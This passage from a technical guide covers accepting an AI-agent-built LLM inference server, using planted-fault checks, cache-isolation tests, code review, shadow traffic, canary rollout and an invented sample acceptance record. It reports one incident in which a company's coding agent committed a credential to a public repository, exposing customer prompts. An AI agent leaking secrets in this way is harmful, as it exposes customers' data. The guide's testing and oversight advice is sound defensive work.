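| Check | Mask error | Top-p error | Cache error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention kernel at lengths 64, 128 and 256 | misses | misses | misses |
| Attention kernel at lengths 63, 64 and 65 | **finds** | misses | misses |
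| Teacher-forced tokens in one prefill pass | misses | misses | misses |
| Five greedy replies of 128 tokens | probably finds | misses | misses |
| Sampler with fixed logits | misses | **finds** | misses |
| Unrelated prompts, alone and under load | misses | misses | misses |
| Same passage after different openings, cold and warm cache | misses | misses | **finds** |

Each 128-token reply passes two of the lengths that trigger the mask error, so five replies include ten affected steps. If the error changes the chosen token one time in five, the probability that at least one token changes is 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%. The load test misses the error because it compares two runs of the same server, and both contain it.

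In the earlier four-token example with a top-p of 0.9, a correct sampler draws the third token 15.8% of the time. A sampler with the top-p error never draws it, so 100 draws are enough to make the error obvious.

The cache error occurs only after a particular sequence of requests. User A sends an opening followed by a shared passage. User B sends a different opening, then sends it again followed by the same passage. Both openings fill whole cache blocks. On B's second request, the server reuses the cached entries for B's opening but takes the entries for the passage from A's request, so B's reply depends on keys and values computed from A's text. Repeating B's second request with a cold cache gives a different result.

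A milder version of the fault would pass every row. In this version, the cache compares the whole preceding text correctly but shares its blocks between customers. The replies are right, but a faster first token can reveal that another customer has recently sent the same text. The tester can check for this by sending the same opening text from two accounts and confirming that the second request reports no cached tokens.

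The share of planted faults that pass is an estimate of the harness's false accept rate. In the introductory example, cutting that rate from 10% to 2% would lower the share of accepted candidates that are faulty from 24% to about 6%.

The estimate is uncertain when there are few planted faults. If the harness catches all 20 of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, and that limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. The count for each check also shows which checks catch faults that the others miss.

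### From acceptance to release

Tests of outputs and speed don't cover everything that code can do. On November 21, 2026, Together AI, which runs open models for customers, disclosed a leak of customer prompts in its notice *Security event* (2026). *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's coding agents had committed a credential to a public repository. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that the company had collected for software testing, and an outsider downloaded them.

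A committed credential doesn't change outputs or speed, so code review and automatic credential scans have to catch it. A tester who records live traffic for replays is also storing customer data, and should limit access to it and delete it on schedule. If the test needs only realistic lengths and shared prefixes, the tester can use synthetic text instead.

Together AI also requires human review of the GPU kernels that agents rewrite in its Together Compiler, launched on November 4, 2026. *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that an engineer must approve every change before it reaches production, however well it did in testing. Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* gives a speed of 2,118 tokens per second for a small Llama model, compared with 1,649 for handwritten kernels. But Cross notes that the company has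 not published how the review works, so outsiders can't judge how much the approval adds.

Reviewers may not have time to read all the code. One VibeServe engine for AMD hardware had 14,000 lines about 25 hours after its first speed measurement, and a careful reader covering 300 lines an hour would need about 47 hours to read it. Reviewers can start with the code that handles cache lookups, admission limits, cancelled requests, files and network access, where faults can affect other users or go undetected by the output tests.

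After review, the operator can send the candidate shadow traffic, a copy of live requests whose replies no user sees. Randomly sampled replies differ even between correct servers, so the operator can score a sample of the candidate's replies with the reference instead of comparing them with the old server's. In conversations, shadow traffic rarely tests whether the candidate correctly reuses cache entries for text it generated, because the user's next message follows the old server's reply.

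A limited rollout, or canary release, removes that blind spot by giving the candidate real users. If the service has 100 identical servers, the operator should switch one of them entirely to the candidate. Sending 1% of the traffic to an extra group of servers could leave them nearly idle, and faults that need a full batch or cache wouldn't appear. Each conversation should stay on one version.

At a million requests a day, that one server handles about 10,000. A fault that breaks one request in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. The operator will notice it only if their monitoring can detect it. Crashes and timeouts are easy to count, but detecting fluent wrong answers requires continued scoring with the reference. Other useful signals are changes in reply length, natural stops, valid tool calls, cached tokens and free memory.

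The operator should set the limits for rollback in advance and keep the old server ready to take over. Together AI sells tools for these stages. Its *Running open models in production* lists shadow requests, canary releases and automatic rollback. In *The production platform for open weight AI inference*, also from the company, a customer describes testing new models on a small percentage of traffic and returning to the old version if key metrics get worse. These are the company's descriptions of its own product and concern new model versions, but a new server can go through the same stages.

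Rollback can't recall wrong replies or leaked data. Tests that keep users' data separate therefore have to pass before the first real request.

### An acceptance record

The person who approves a server needs all the evidence in one record, tied to an exact version of the server. The record below shows invented results for a hypothetical server.

**What the tester examined**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
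| Candidate | Commit 7c41e, rebuilt on a clean machine; third submission, with new withheld inputs each time |
| Model | 8 billion parameters, bf16 weights, checksum on file |
| Reference | Hugging Face Transformers, fixed version, same weights and stored token IDs |
| Hardware | One H100, with driver and compiler versions on file |
| Permitted traffic | Text prompts up to 32,000 tokens, replies up to 4,000, at most 64 requests at once; the server rejects anything else |

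**Results**

| Check | Requirement set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Within measured tolerances at all recorded and boundary shapes | 11 of 11 passed |
| Teacher-forced tokens, one decode step at a time | At most 0.5% differ, with no logit gap above 0.4 nats | 0.3% of 20,000; largest gap 0.25 nats |
| Greedy replies | Every first mismatch has a gap of at most 0.4 nats | 61 of 200 diverged, all within the limit |
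| Sampler | Correct frequencies at 40 settings and no excluded tokens | Passed, with 200,000 draws per setting |
| Task accuracy | Largest loss compatible with the data is under 1 point | Observed loss 0.13 points, upper limit 0.55, on 6,200 paired questions |
| Server under load | Replies differ from solo runs only at near-ties, and memory becomes free | Passed on 2,000 requests, with 214 preemptions and 90 cancellations |
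| Separation of users | No cached tokens shared between accounts | Passed |
| Speed | Whole 95% interval above 1.05 times tuned vLLM | 1.18 times (1.11 to 1.25) on eight withheld seeds |
| Bandwidth limit | At least 4.8 ms per token for one user, without speculative decoding | 5.4 ms |
| Harness | At least 90% of planted faults found, and no sound version rejected | 23 of 24 found; 0 of 10 sound runs rejected |

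**Decision**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known gap | The harness missed wrong log-probabilities after a stop string, so the server doesn't return log-probabilities |
| Code review | Two engineers read the cache, scheduler and network code; credential scan found nothing |
| Release | Two days of shadow traffic, then one of 100 servers for seven days, then 10, then all |
| Roll back if | Errors exceed 0.1%, p99 time to first token rises by 20%, or any scored reply has a token more than 0.4 nats below the reference's top token under greedy decoding |
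| Approved by | The engineer responsible for the service, who did not run the agent |
| Expires when | The code, weights, compiler, driver, GPU type or permitted traffic changes |
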